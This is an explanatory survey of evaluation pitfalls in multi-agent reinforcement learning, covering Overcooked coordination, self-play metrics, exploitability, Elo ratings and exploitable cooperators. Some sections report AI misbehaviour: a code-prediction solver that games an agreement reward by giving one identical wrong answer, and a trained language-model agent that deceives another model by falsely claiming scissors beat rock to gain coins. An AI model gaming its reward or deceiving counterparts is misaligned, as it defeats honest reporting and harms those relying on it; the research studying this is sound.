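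### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the later evidence comes from Overcooked, a cooperative video game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. They share the reward for each delivery, usually 20 points.

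Carroll and colleagues also built a model that imitates human players. Agents from self-play and population training did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was weaker but still present with real people. Carroll and colleagues argue that agents which expect an optimal partner, or one like themselves, can settle on ways of coordinating that people don't understand.

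Under this explanation, the problem resembles a clash of conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative explanation, that agents meet too narrow a range of situations in training. The study kept self-play but started training episodes from a wider range of situations. The agents still trained only with their usual partners, so they could still develop their own conventions.

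In the Forced Coordination layout, the cooks work in separate areas and must pass items across a counter. Agents trained the ordinary way did well in self-play, but some pairs from different runs failed completely. When agents trained from varied starting situations, the cross-play score came within eight points of the self-play score. In two other layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the gap in the original Overcooked, and that most of its layouts have simple solutions with few alternative conventions.

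The first conclusion is well supported, because the experiment widened coverage without adding new partners, but the second is less secure. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found clear conventions among self-play agents in Coordination Ring. When a cook stood in the bottom left corner with an onion, some agents preferred to set off clockwise around the kitchen and others anticlockwise. In Counter Circuit, the agents similarly split between two actions.

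These findings are compatible because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. A cook who has practised meeting a partner head-on can notice that the partner is going the other way and turn around. The four drivers could not adjust in this way because they chose their sides without seeing what the other driver would do. Varied starting situations may therefore have taught the cooks to recover from clashes as well as to handle misplaced ingredients. If so, poor coverage explains why the cooks' different conventions hurt their performance so much.

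The size of the gap also depends heavily on the layout. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten self-play agents on each of the five original layouts. The average score fell from 287 in self-play to 41 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, but only from 500 to 499 in Asymmetric Advantages, so an average over the five layouts would not describe either result.

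### More levels and more partners

If narrow experience causes failure, broader experience should help. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) tested this in four games: apple picking, traffic navigation, a version of Overcooked, and two-on-two Capture the Flag.

McKee and colleagues trained agents in self-play on four games, using between 1 and 10,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on 100 new levels. In all four games, the difference between scores on training and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and was close to zero at about 1,000. In Capture the Flag, they also had the agents compete with one another on a level they had all trained on and on new levels, and rated the results with Elo, the system used in chess.

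| Training levels | Elo on a training level | Elo on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Between 100 and 10,000 levels, the rating fell by 121 points on the training level and rose by 121 on new levels. A 121-point gap means the stronger side should win about two games in three. An experimenter who judged progress by the training level would stop at 100 levels and miss the later improvement.

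In the apple game, the highest rewards went to agents trained on one level and placed with five agents trained on 10,000 levels. The lowest went to agents trained on 10,000 levels and placed with agents trained on one. Broad training helped an agent's co-players more than the agent itself, so an agent's low return in this game was a poor guide to how well it had learned.

In a second experiment, McKee and colleagues varied the co-players instead of the levels. They trained groups of one, two, four or eight agents on a single level, and also groups of 16 in Capture the Flag. In larger groups, two agents chosen at random were more likely to act differently in the same situation. This variety helped in only two of the four games. The Capture the Flag rating rose from 751 for agents trained alone to 1145 for groups of 16, and groups of four achieved about three-quarters of that gain. Larger groups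 also helped in Overcooked. In apple picking and traffic navigation, agents from groups of eight did no better than agents trained alone.

### Saved copies as less skilled partners

Fictitious Co-Play is a widely used way to provide varied partners. The experimenter trains several self-play agents from different seeds and saves copies at several points during training. A new agent then trains with this pool. The saved copies are meant to represent partners with different levels of skill (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*).

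An early copy may be a poor substitute for an inexperienced person. Its mistakes may follow no plan because it has not finished learning, whereas a beginner often has a clear plan but carries it out slowly or by a bad route. Kang and colleagues make a related criticism of existing methods for varying partners, which they argue often produce partners that are too similar or that vary without structure.

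Zhang and colleagues found some evidence in favour of saved copies. They trained a classifier to tell from an agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and applied it to games with people. The people it classed as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. But the relationship was loose, and experience is only a rough measure of skill.

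### Blocking the usual route

Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, creates partners that are competent but do the task in unusual ways. The program picks a state that agents have visited and penalises the partners for coming near it, so they must find another way to do the task. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, without knowing which state is blocked. As training continues, the program blocks essential states less often, because a partner that cannot reach them, such as a cook who cannot collect a dish, is of little use.

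Kang and colleagues compared State-Blocked Coordination (SBC) with earlier methods by running each with ten seeds. The table gives self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP) scores for ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and SBC in four Overcooked layouts.

| Layout | Self-play, SP | Self-play, XP | FCP, SP | FCP, XP | SBC, SP | SBC, XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 | 246 | 168 |
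| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 224 | 227 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 128 | 140 | 193 | 160 |

In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play has the highest self-play score and by far the lowest cross-play score. The gap between the two scores is also misleading on its own. In Counter Circuit, it is only 4 points for Fictitious Co-Play and 78 for State-Blocked Coordination, yet State-Blocked Coordination scores 61 points more with new partners.

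The blocked partners account for much of the improvement. Without them, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38.3, close to the score for ordinary self-play. Training only with blocked partners gave 68.6. The comparison with other methods may somewhat favour this method, because Kang and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty and the number of blocked states for each layout. The method also performed best with partners trained by other methods and in a study with 40 people.

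The difference was greatest in a task where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must spread out to four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with training partners and 77.4 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236.3, and State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 and 957.2.

Kang and colleagues blame the large number of possible conventions, but a simple calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. At each step, the team receives 10 points for covering four goals, 5 for three, 2 for two and 1 for one. Suppose each agent heads for a fixed goal chosen independently at random, and agents with the same goal block each other completely. All four goals differ with probability 24/256. With probability 144/256, two agents collide and the other two reach separate goals. With probability 48/256, three collide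 and one succeeds. Otherwise, nobody reaches a goal. The average is therefore

(24 × 10 + 144 × 2 + 48 × 1)/256 = 2.25 points per step,

or about 223 over the 99 steps implied by the top score of 990. Ordinary self-play scored only about a third of this in cross-play. Some agents probably failed to reach goals that nobody else was heading for, as might happen if they had never learned what to do when their teammates moved in unexpected ways.

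### New partners in new places

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the environment. Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play, first trains a pool of self-play agents on many generated layouts and saves copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then trains with this pool on many layouts. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions.

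In one test, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions, but self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. An earlier method, which trained self-play agents on many goal positions, handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much reward as Cross Environment Co-Play. The earlier method's agents had learned from varied environments how to find the goals, but not how to predict which one a new partner would choose.

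In Overcooked, Cross Environment Co-Play had the best average cross-play score on the five original layouts, even though it had not trained on them and most of its competitors had. It also did better than the earlier varied-environment method on 100 other new layouts, where methods trained on single layouts failed. In a study with 73 people on two of the original layouts, it scored significantly higher than the five other methods. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the cross-play score, so the variety of partners and layouts does not explain all of the improvement.

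Greater differences between partners did not guarantee better results, because differences help only if they prepare an agent for the partners it will meet. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each pool behaved in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. Their own pool averaged 0.299 over the five layouts, the lowest of the four pools. CoMeDi, a method that deliberately trains partners to differ, had the highest average, 0.429, but scored lower than their pool in cross-play.

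### Partners outside the pool

With a pool of n equally likely partners p₁ to pₙ, the training reward curve plots

(1/n) × the sum of all J(π, pₖ).

This average can hide a failure within the pool. An agent that earns 200 with 29 partners and nothing with the thirtieth still averages 193. Plotting the return with each partner separately would expose this failure. But no combination of these curves includes J(π, q), the return with a partner q from outside the pool. Such a partner may lead the team into states that the pool never reaches.

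Adding seeds to the pool may not supply the missing partners. *Other-Play* and similar methods address different ways to reach the same maximum reward, but a person may not be trying to maximise it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so fully trained self-play agents make onion soup whatever their seed. A person who dislikes onions might use only tomatoes, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play then spoils that person's soup. The paper proposes including partners with different preferences, even when those preferences earn less reward. The designer then has to think of the preferences that matter, because the training scores don't show when one is missing.

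## Competitive self-play, where the average score cannot show progress

In a cooperative game, the training curve rises as the team learns, even if the agents later fail with new partners. But when an agent learns a two-player zero-sum game by playing copies of itself, its average score does not rise.

The two returns in such a game add up to zero. If the game is also symmetric, neither seat has an advantage, and two copies of a policy π must earn the same return. That return has to equal its own negative:

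J(π, π) = −J(π, π), so J(π, π) = 0.

When an agent plays a two-player game against a copy of itself, its win rate is 50 percent if a draw counts as half a win, whether it is a beginner or the best player in the world. In a symmetric game with n players and one winner, each copy wins 1/n of the time.

As with any agent whose co-players change, the change in the curve has two parts, one from the agent's own improvement and one from the change in its opponent. Suppose training turns π₁ into π₂ for both players. The agent's own improvement, measured against the new opponent, is J(π₂, π₂) − J(π₁, π₂), which equals J(π₂, π₁), the margin by which the new policy beats the old one. The change due to the stronger opponent is J(π₁, π₂) − J(π₁, π₁), which equals −J(π₂, π₁). The two parts always cancel, however large the improvement.

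Some systems train two separate networks against each other instead of copies of one network. One network's score can then rise, but only by as much as the other's falls. A win rate that stays near 50 percent shows only that the two are evenly matched, and both may be getting worse.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses rock averages 0 against an identical player, and so does a player who chooses among the three actions at random with equal probability. But an opponent can beat the first player every round by playing paper, while no opponent can beat the second on average.

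Exploitability measures this difference. A symmetric zero-sum game has a value of 0, so a policy's exploitability is the most any opponent can win from it on average. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent earns r − s on average by playing paper, s − p by playing rock and p − r by playing scissors. The exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. They add up to zero, so the largest cannot be negative, and it is zero only when r, p and s are all 1/3.

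| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Self-play score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The game also shows how training can cycle. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock and repeatedly learns a best response to a copy of itself. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy beats the previous one in every round, but the agent's exploitability is 1 at every step.

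By the time the agent plays scissors, it can no longer beat scissors or even draw with rock. Researchers call this forgetting. Once the opponents abandon a strategy, later learning can overwrite the agent's counter to it without lowering the training return, for the same reason that poor state coverage goes unnoticed in cooperative games. If the strategy comes back, the agent has to learn the counter again.

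One way to break the cycle is to train against a mixture of past policies. An agent gains nothing by favouring one action against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

The even mixture is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, so if the opponent cannot gain by changing its policy, the agent cannot lose by that change. An equilibrium policy therefore earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, including those it never met in training.

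The guarantee does not ensure large wins. The even mixture earns 0 against a player who always chooses rock, when paper would earn 1. The guarantee also applies only if training reaches the equilibrium, and for many algorithms the proof concerns the average of all the policies played during training. In the cycle above, the average of rock, paper and scissors is the even mixture, which has exploitability 0. The agent's policy at any moment has exploitability 1, so an experimenter who keeps only the last policy loses the guarantee.

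In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright explain why the guarantee fails with more players. They define a policy's vulnerability as its return with the players it trained with minus its lowest return when the other players switch policies. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a self-play policy's vulnerability equals its exploitability.

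The example has three players. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. Player 0 either defends, which always earns 0, or relaxes and loses 1 to each player that attacks it. If one attacker targets the other while the other is attacking player 0, the first wins 1 from the second. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains.

Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Each player earns 0, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would win 1 from player 0 and lose 1 to player 2, so it would still earn 0. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody is attacking it. But if new players take the other two seats and both attack player 0, it loses 2. This can happen because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one player changing strategy alone, and here two players change together.

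Another problem is that agents that learn together can come to rely on their shared history to coordinate their choices, much as drivers rely on a traffic light. An agent no longer has that history when it plays with agents it did not train with. MacQueen and Wright note that even if every player takes its policy from the same coordinated solution, the policies together may not be an equilibrium once the coordination is gone.

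They prove that self-play is still safe in some games with many players. The game must be close to a collection of separate two-player zero-sum contests, and an equilibrium of the whole game must be close to an equilibrium in each contest. If δ measures the error in treating the game as separate contests, and γ is the most a player could gain by changing policy in any one contest, the vulnerability with n players is at most

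(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In the three-player example, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the limit is 2, exactly what player 0 can lose.

MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, a simplified game with eight cards. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004 around the policies that a standard self-play algorithm learned, so the vulnerability was at most about 0.026. The limits averaged 2.5 times the largest loss observed. But these figures cover only opponents that learned by the same algorithm from other starting points. A player with an unusual style could take the game outside the region where the approximation holds. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play agents form incompatible conventions.

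### Territory Paint Wars

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, describes two agents that got worse while their win rate against each other stayed level. The agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10 × 10 grid and colour the tiles they step on. An agent can use a turn to lock its current tile so that the opponent can't take it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. Pink and Green have separate networks and learn at the same time with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

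After 84,000 training episodes, an early version won only 26.8 percent of games against an opponent that acted at random. Singh traced this to five faults in the program, including one that repeated the bonus for locking tiles at every later step. After Singh corrected them, Pink won 73.5 percent of games against the random opponent at episode 8,000 but only 21.6 percent at episode 12,000. Pink had become worse than a random player, which would win half its games against the same opponent. Its win rate against Green stayed near 50 percent throughout.

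Singh's explanation is that Pink and Green adapted to each other's habits until neither could play well against anyone else. The paper describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium policy for winning this game could not lose on average to a random player. Each new lock earned 0.5 for the agent that placed it without reducing the opponent's reward, while winning the game earned only 1. The rewards were therefore not zero-sum, and the agents may instead have come close to an equilibrium in a different game, where locking tiles mattered more than winning.

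To prevent the collapse, Singh replaced Green with the random player in 20 percent of training episodes. At episode 12,000, Pink won an average of 77.1 percent of games against the random player over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Pink's win rate ranged from 55.7 to 93.9 percent across the seeds.

Random opponents were not enough in one version, which Singh trained without scaling the network's inputs to a common range. Pink's win rate in training reached 97 to 100 percent by episode 8,400, but at episode 12,000 it won only 12.6 percent of games against the random player. A training win rate near 100 percent was as poor a guide as one near 50 percent, though Pink may have declined in the 3,600 episodes between the two measurements.

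This is a single-author preprint about one small game, and it documents the original collapse in only one run, so how often the collapse happens is unknown. Singh reports a very small probability that the improvement is due to chance, but calculates it by treating the 21.6 percent from that run as an exact baseline. If runs without random opponents vary as much as the ten runs with them, 21.6 percent is still more than four standard deviations below the average of those ten, so some real effect is likely.

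The remedy is harder to judge because the random player is both the training opponent and the test opponent. The 77.1 percent shows that Pink can keep beating an opponent it continues to practise against, but not that it would do better against a third kind of player.

### When old opponents do not help

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found that plain self-play did better than training against old opponents in a four-player card game. Each player starts with 13 cards and tries to get rid of them first. The winner scores one point for every card the others still hold, and each loser loses one point for every card left in their hand. The scores add up to zero, so when four copies of any policy play each other, each copy averages 0 points and wins a quarter of the games.

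Patwa therefore measured progress against three scripted opponents. Random picks any legal move, Greedy plays its weakest legal combination, and Smart follows hand-written rules that look ahead a little. In each of 1,000 test games, one trained agent faced three copies of the same scripted opponent.

These tests revealed differences that self-play scores would not have shown, since each agent wins 25 percent of games against copies of itself. For example, an agent trained with PPO and no entropy bonus won 37.1 percent of games against Smart, compared with 43.5 percent with a moderate bonus and 39.7 percent with a larger one.

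Patwa then compared three sources of training opponents, using PPO and Monte Carlo Q, an algorithm that learns to predict the final score after each move. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Algorithm and training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| PPO, saved earlier selves | 88.7 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
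| Monte Carlo Q, current self | 80.5 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| Monte Carlo Q, saved earlier selves | 75.4 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9 | 46.7 | 29.9 |

Training an agent against its current self gave the best result in every column, even against Smart, where an agent trained only against Smart should have had the advantage. Patwa suggests that Smart's fixed rules lead to a narrow range of situations, so an agent that trains only against it explores too little. Old copies of the agent offer more variety, but the agent then spends much of its practice on mistakes it can already exploit.

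The evidence for this ranking is modest. Each row comes from one training run, and Patwa advises caution about small differences. With PPO, the advantage over training on earlier selves is 1.4 to 3.2 points, or about 1 to 1.5 standard errors, counting only variation across the test games. With Monte Carlo Q, the advantage is larger, at 3.7 to 6.1 points, but a second training run could change it.

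Two differences between the studies could explain their results. Players get new cards in each game of Big 2, so even copies of one policy meet a wide range of situations, whereas every game of Territory Paint Wars starts from the same position. Big 2 training was also short, at 5,000 batches of 64 games, so the agent may have forgotten too little for practice against old opponents to help. Patwa expects that old opponents might help over a longer period.

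### Language models as their own opponents

Developers also train language models in games where one role sets problems and the other solves them. If one role's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum but not symmetric. The solver's average reward can then change, but it depends on both the solver's skill and the difficulty of the problems.

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives an answer, searches a collection of documents and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then searches for the answer. If the solver succeeds in 70 percent of its attempts at a question, its average reward is 0.7 and the proposer's is 0.3. The proposer could win by writing unanswerable questions, so the program first checks that the solver can answer each question when given the documents the proposer found,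 mixed with some irrelevant ones.

Lu and colleagues compared the full method with versions that trained only one role while the other stayed fixed. They followed accuracy on two outside sets of questions during training and tested the final models on seven. Before training, the model answered 41.5 percent of the test questions correctly on average.

| Role trained | Reward in the game | Accuracy on the two outside sets | Final average, seven sets |
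|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | Rises, then levels off near 0.9 | Rises, then falls | 44.2% |
| Proposer only | Rises | Falls, then recovers slightly | 41.7% |
| Both | Rises, then dips slightly | Rises and holds | 49.5% |

Reward and outside accuracy diverged in both versions with a fixed opponent. The solver that trained alone soon mastered the fixed proposer's questions, and further practice on them made it less accurate on other questions. When both roles trained, the solver's reward dipped while its outside accuracy held steady. Lu and colleagues attribute the dip to harder questions from the improving proposer. This explanation fits the results, but giving the later questions to an earlier solver would test it more directly by showing how much harder they had become.

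The final averages also hide large differences. The model trained only as a proposer had almost the same final average as the untrained model, but its accuracy rose from 36.4 to 50.4 percent on one set of questions and fell from 51.2 to 32.0 percent on another.

In Search Self-play, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in agents whose weights never change. Their system, TactiCrafter, uses a language model to control a team of two in Minecraft. Between episodes, it updates only its written notes on its tactics, how the game works and the opposing team's apparent strategy.

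TactiCrafter played 20 episodes against an identical system in each of two games. At intervals, Schipper and colleagues tested it against scripted teams and recorded its points minus theirs. In Mushroom War, where teams mostly gather mushrooms in their own areas, the difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In Dash & Dine, where teams farm, cook and can ruin each other's crops, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes.

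Schipper and colleagues attribute the gain in Mushroom War to more efficient play, since the opponent's strategy has little effect in that game. The opponent's strategy matters much more in Dash & Dine, and they attribute the decline there to TactiCrafter fitting its tactics to an opponent like itself. A second experiment supports this explanation. After five episodes against one scripted team, TactiCrafter won 60 percent of Dash & Dine games against the same team and 44 percent against a different one. In Mushroom War, it won 33 percent against either team, although its point difference was about 4 points better against the familiar one. Schipper and colleagues propose erasing the notes on the opponent before a new match and keeping those on the game. This isn't possible when both kinds of knowledge are mixed in a network's weights.

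The self-play experiment is small. There were three repeats, and each test used one episode against each scripted team.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the training reward climbs to its maximum as the model stops answering correctly. The researchers trained a model to write short Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict their output, as the solver. The proposer earned more when the solver failed. In some versions, the solver earned a reward for the correct output. In others, it answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the share of the 16 that agreed with it.

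Pu and colleagues also varied a filter on the proposer's programs. The strict filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any program in a readable format entered training. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where each program can have only one output. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test problems.

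| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the agreement reward and no filter, the solver in Python learned to give the same wrong answer every time, because any answer earns the full reward if all 16 answers match. Within about 200 training steps, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy was close to 0. Rewarding correct outputs didn't help in Python, because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run. In the tiny language, where a program's output cannot change between runs, accuracy stayed near its starting level.

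The choice of test could also hide the failure. When the filter let through 40 percent of the invalid programs, accuracy on the training task fell to 0.004, but an average that included other coding tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Pu and colleagues used one 4-billion-parameter model and report no repeated runs, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere. The collapse without a filter is better supported because it occurred in all four Python versions.

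### Comparing an agent with its past selves

If an agent plays the same fixed opponent at every test, only its own policy can change the score. But once the agent wins every game, the score can't show further improvement, and beating that opponent may require only a narrow skill. Patwa's three scripted players are a more informative test than Singh's single random player, although all three are much simpler than a skilled person.

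Saved copies of the agent, called checkpoints, provide a range of stronger opponents without extra training. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, used them to test simulated robots in four contests, including sumo wrestling, air hockey and boxing. The robots trained against a pool of their past selves, meeting the latest one 60 to 80 percent of the time. Rho and colleagues then played the final policy against checkpoints from the whole of training, with 1,000 games per pairing in each of three runs. The final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint.

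That threshold is easy to reach when draws are common. If a share d of the games between two equal policies are draws, each policy wins (1 − d)/2 of the games and so wins or draws (1 + d)/2, which is always at least half. Counting each draw as half a win would make the test stricter. The boxing result is stronger, because the final policy won more than 80 percent of games against every earlier checkpoint.

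These checkpoints had also been training opponents, so the test shows that the robots could still deal with them. It does not show how the robots would handle an unfamiliar style. In sumo, Rho and colleagues went beyond checkpoints and had four people play five games each against the final policy. The people won two of the 20 games.

Testing only against the latest checkpoint would be much less useful, because in the rock-paper-scissors cycle each new policy beats its predecessor, which looks like steady progress. Testing against all earlier policies reveals the cycle, because the agent beats one, draws with another and loses to the third.

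### Why one rating can mislead

Researchers often condense many such results into an Elo rating, as McKee and colleagues did for Capture the Flag. The system gives each player a number and predicts the score of player A against player B from the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76 percent. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be the favourite against C.

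Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. If one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, and they play one another equally often, each scores 50 percent overall and all three get the same rating. The ratings predict an even contest in every pairing, but in each pairing the same player wins every game.

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. If a second player who always chooses rock joins, paper beats two of its three opponents and scissors loses to two. The ratings that best fit these results put paper 92 points above the two rock players and scissors 92 points below them. The 183-point difference (after rounding) corresponds to an expected score of 74 percent for paper against scissors, but paper loses every game. The extra copy of rock alone produced the difference in rating.

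A pool of checkpoints from one training run can have the same bias, because many of them may share a playing style. An agent that learns to beat that style gains rating points even if it becomes weaker against other styles.

Ratings can rise forever without any improvement. Suppose each new policy plays only its predecessor and scores 76 percent, so its rating is 200 points higher than its predecessor's. If the policies repeat in a cycle of three, the rating has risen by 600 points when the agent returns to its original policy.

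A table of results for every pairing avoids these errors, since a cycle shows up as a later policy losing to an earlier one that its predecessor could beat. But the table covers only the policies in the pool. If every checkpoint plays rock, every entry is a draw, even though every checkpoint would lose to any opponent that plays paper.

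## Cooperators that can be exploited and team scores that hide idle agents

In a mixed-motive game, unlike a zero-sum one, all the players can gain by cooperating. Researchers therefore often track the collective return, which is the sum or average of all the agents' returns. A high collective return shows that the agents do well as a group, but not how they would respond to a player who exploits them or which of them contributed.

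### Cooperators that never met a defector

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

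| | Return with a copy of itself | Return against a constant defector | Defector's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |

Tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round against the defector and 1 in each of the other nine. In training, the two policies look identical. They also earn 30 each when paired with each other, so cross-play between them shows no gap.

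If an agent's partners never defect during training, its response to defection cannot affect its return, so it has no reason to learn a good one. Rewarding agents for the pair's total return makes this worse, because against a constant defector the pair earns 5 per round if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. An agent trained on the total would learn to keep cooperating even if it met this defector in training. The total is also a poor test score because it ranks the exploited agent higher. Over ten rounds against the defector, the total is 50 with an unconditional cooperator and only 23 with tit-for-tat.

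Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, depending on who has the better rock-paper-scissors hand. Neither sees the other's hand, so they exchange messages before each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Each player averages 50 per round if all the coins always go to the player who values them more, but only 27.5 if both always ask for all ten.

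Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, with eight seeds each. Agents rewarded for their own returns became defectors that asked for all the coins. Agents rewarded for the sum of both returns became cooperators. The third method, Advantage Alignment, encourages actions that benefit the other player when the agent has recently done well, and discourages those actions when the agent has done badly. The table gives average rewards per round.

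| Training method | With a copy of itself | Against a defector | Defector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The method with the best score in training did worst against defectors. The pair's total score would again have hidden this, since a cooperator and a defector together scored 68.1, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a defector scored 56.2.

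Generosity explains only part of the cooperators' low score. A cooperator that always knew which player valued the coins more would average 25 against a defector, because it would get half the coins when they were worth 10 to it and none when they were worth 1. The cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they seem to have misjudged the hands as well, perhaps because they had never exchanged messages with these agents before.

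A general-purpose model with no training in the game could also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a smaller agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The agent's reward rose while the fixed model's fell. Sometimes the agent claimed that scissors beat rock, and the fixed model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Agents trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

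Two of Advantage Alignment's eight seeds ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a model from another family with it failed.

### Fair teams and adaptive agents

A defector can take everything without lowering the collective return. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies a game in which six agents each choose, at each of 100 steps, to claim one unit of a resource or yield. A lone claimant gets the whole unit, while several claimants lose a fraction c of it and share the rest. If nobody claims the unit, it goes to the agent that has the least.

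One training method rewarded a measure of welfare that gives the most weight to the worst-off agent. Its agents learned to yield. They collected all 100 units and shared them almost equally, at about 16.7 each. Savcı then froze the team and trained a defector to join it. The defector took all 100 units, so the total did not change.

Savcı's method, CAN, trains the team against a growing collection of defectors and rewards only the cooperators' returns. The team collected 98 percent of the resource when no defector was present, and a newly trained defector got only 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share. Training the earlier fairness methods against the same defectors did not fix them, which suggests that such training is not enough if the reward gives agents no reason to resist. CAN's protection weakened against a defector that claimed at every step, especially when conflict destroyed most of the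 resource. These figures come from one small game. In other games and with other team sizes, Savcı found that protection held only to the extent that agents could gain by contesting a defector's claim.

Agents that respond to their opponents can still be vulnerable to what researchers call extortion. Suppose an opponent in a long prisoner's dilemma always defects after the agent defects, but cooperates 60 percent of the time after the agent cooperates. Always cooperating earns the agent 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, compared with 1 for always defecting and 1.7 for alternating. An agent that learns the best response will therefore always cooperate, while its opponent earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round.

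In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) observed extortion in 100-round games. They trained an agent against many simple strategies chosen at random, and it learned to identify each opponent and adapt within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

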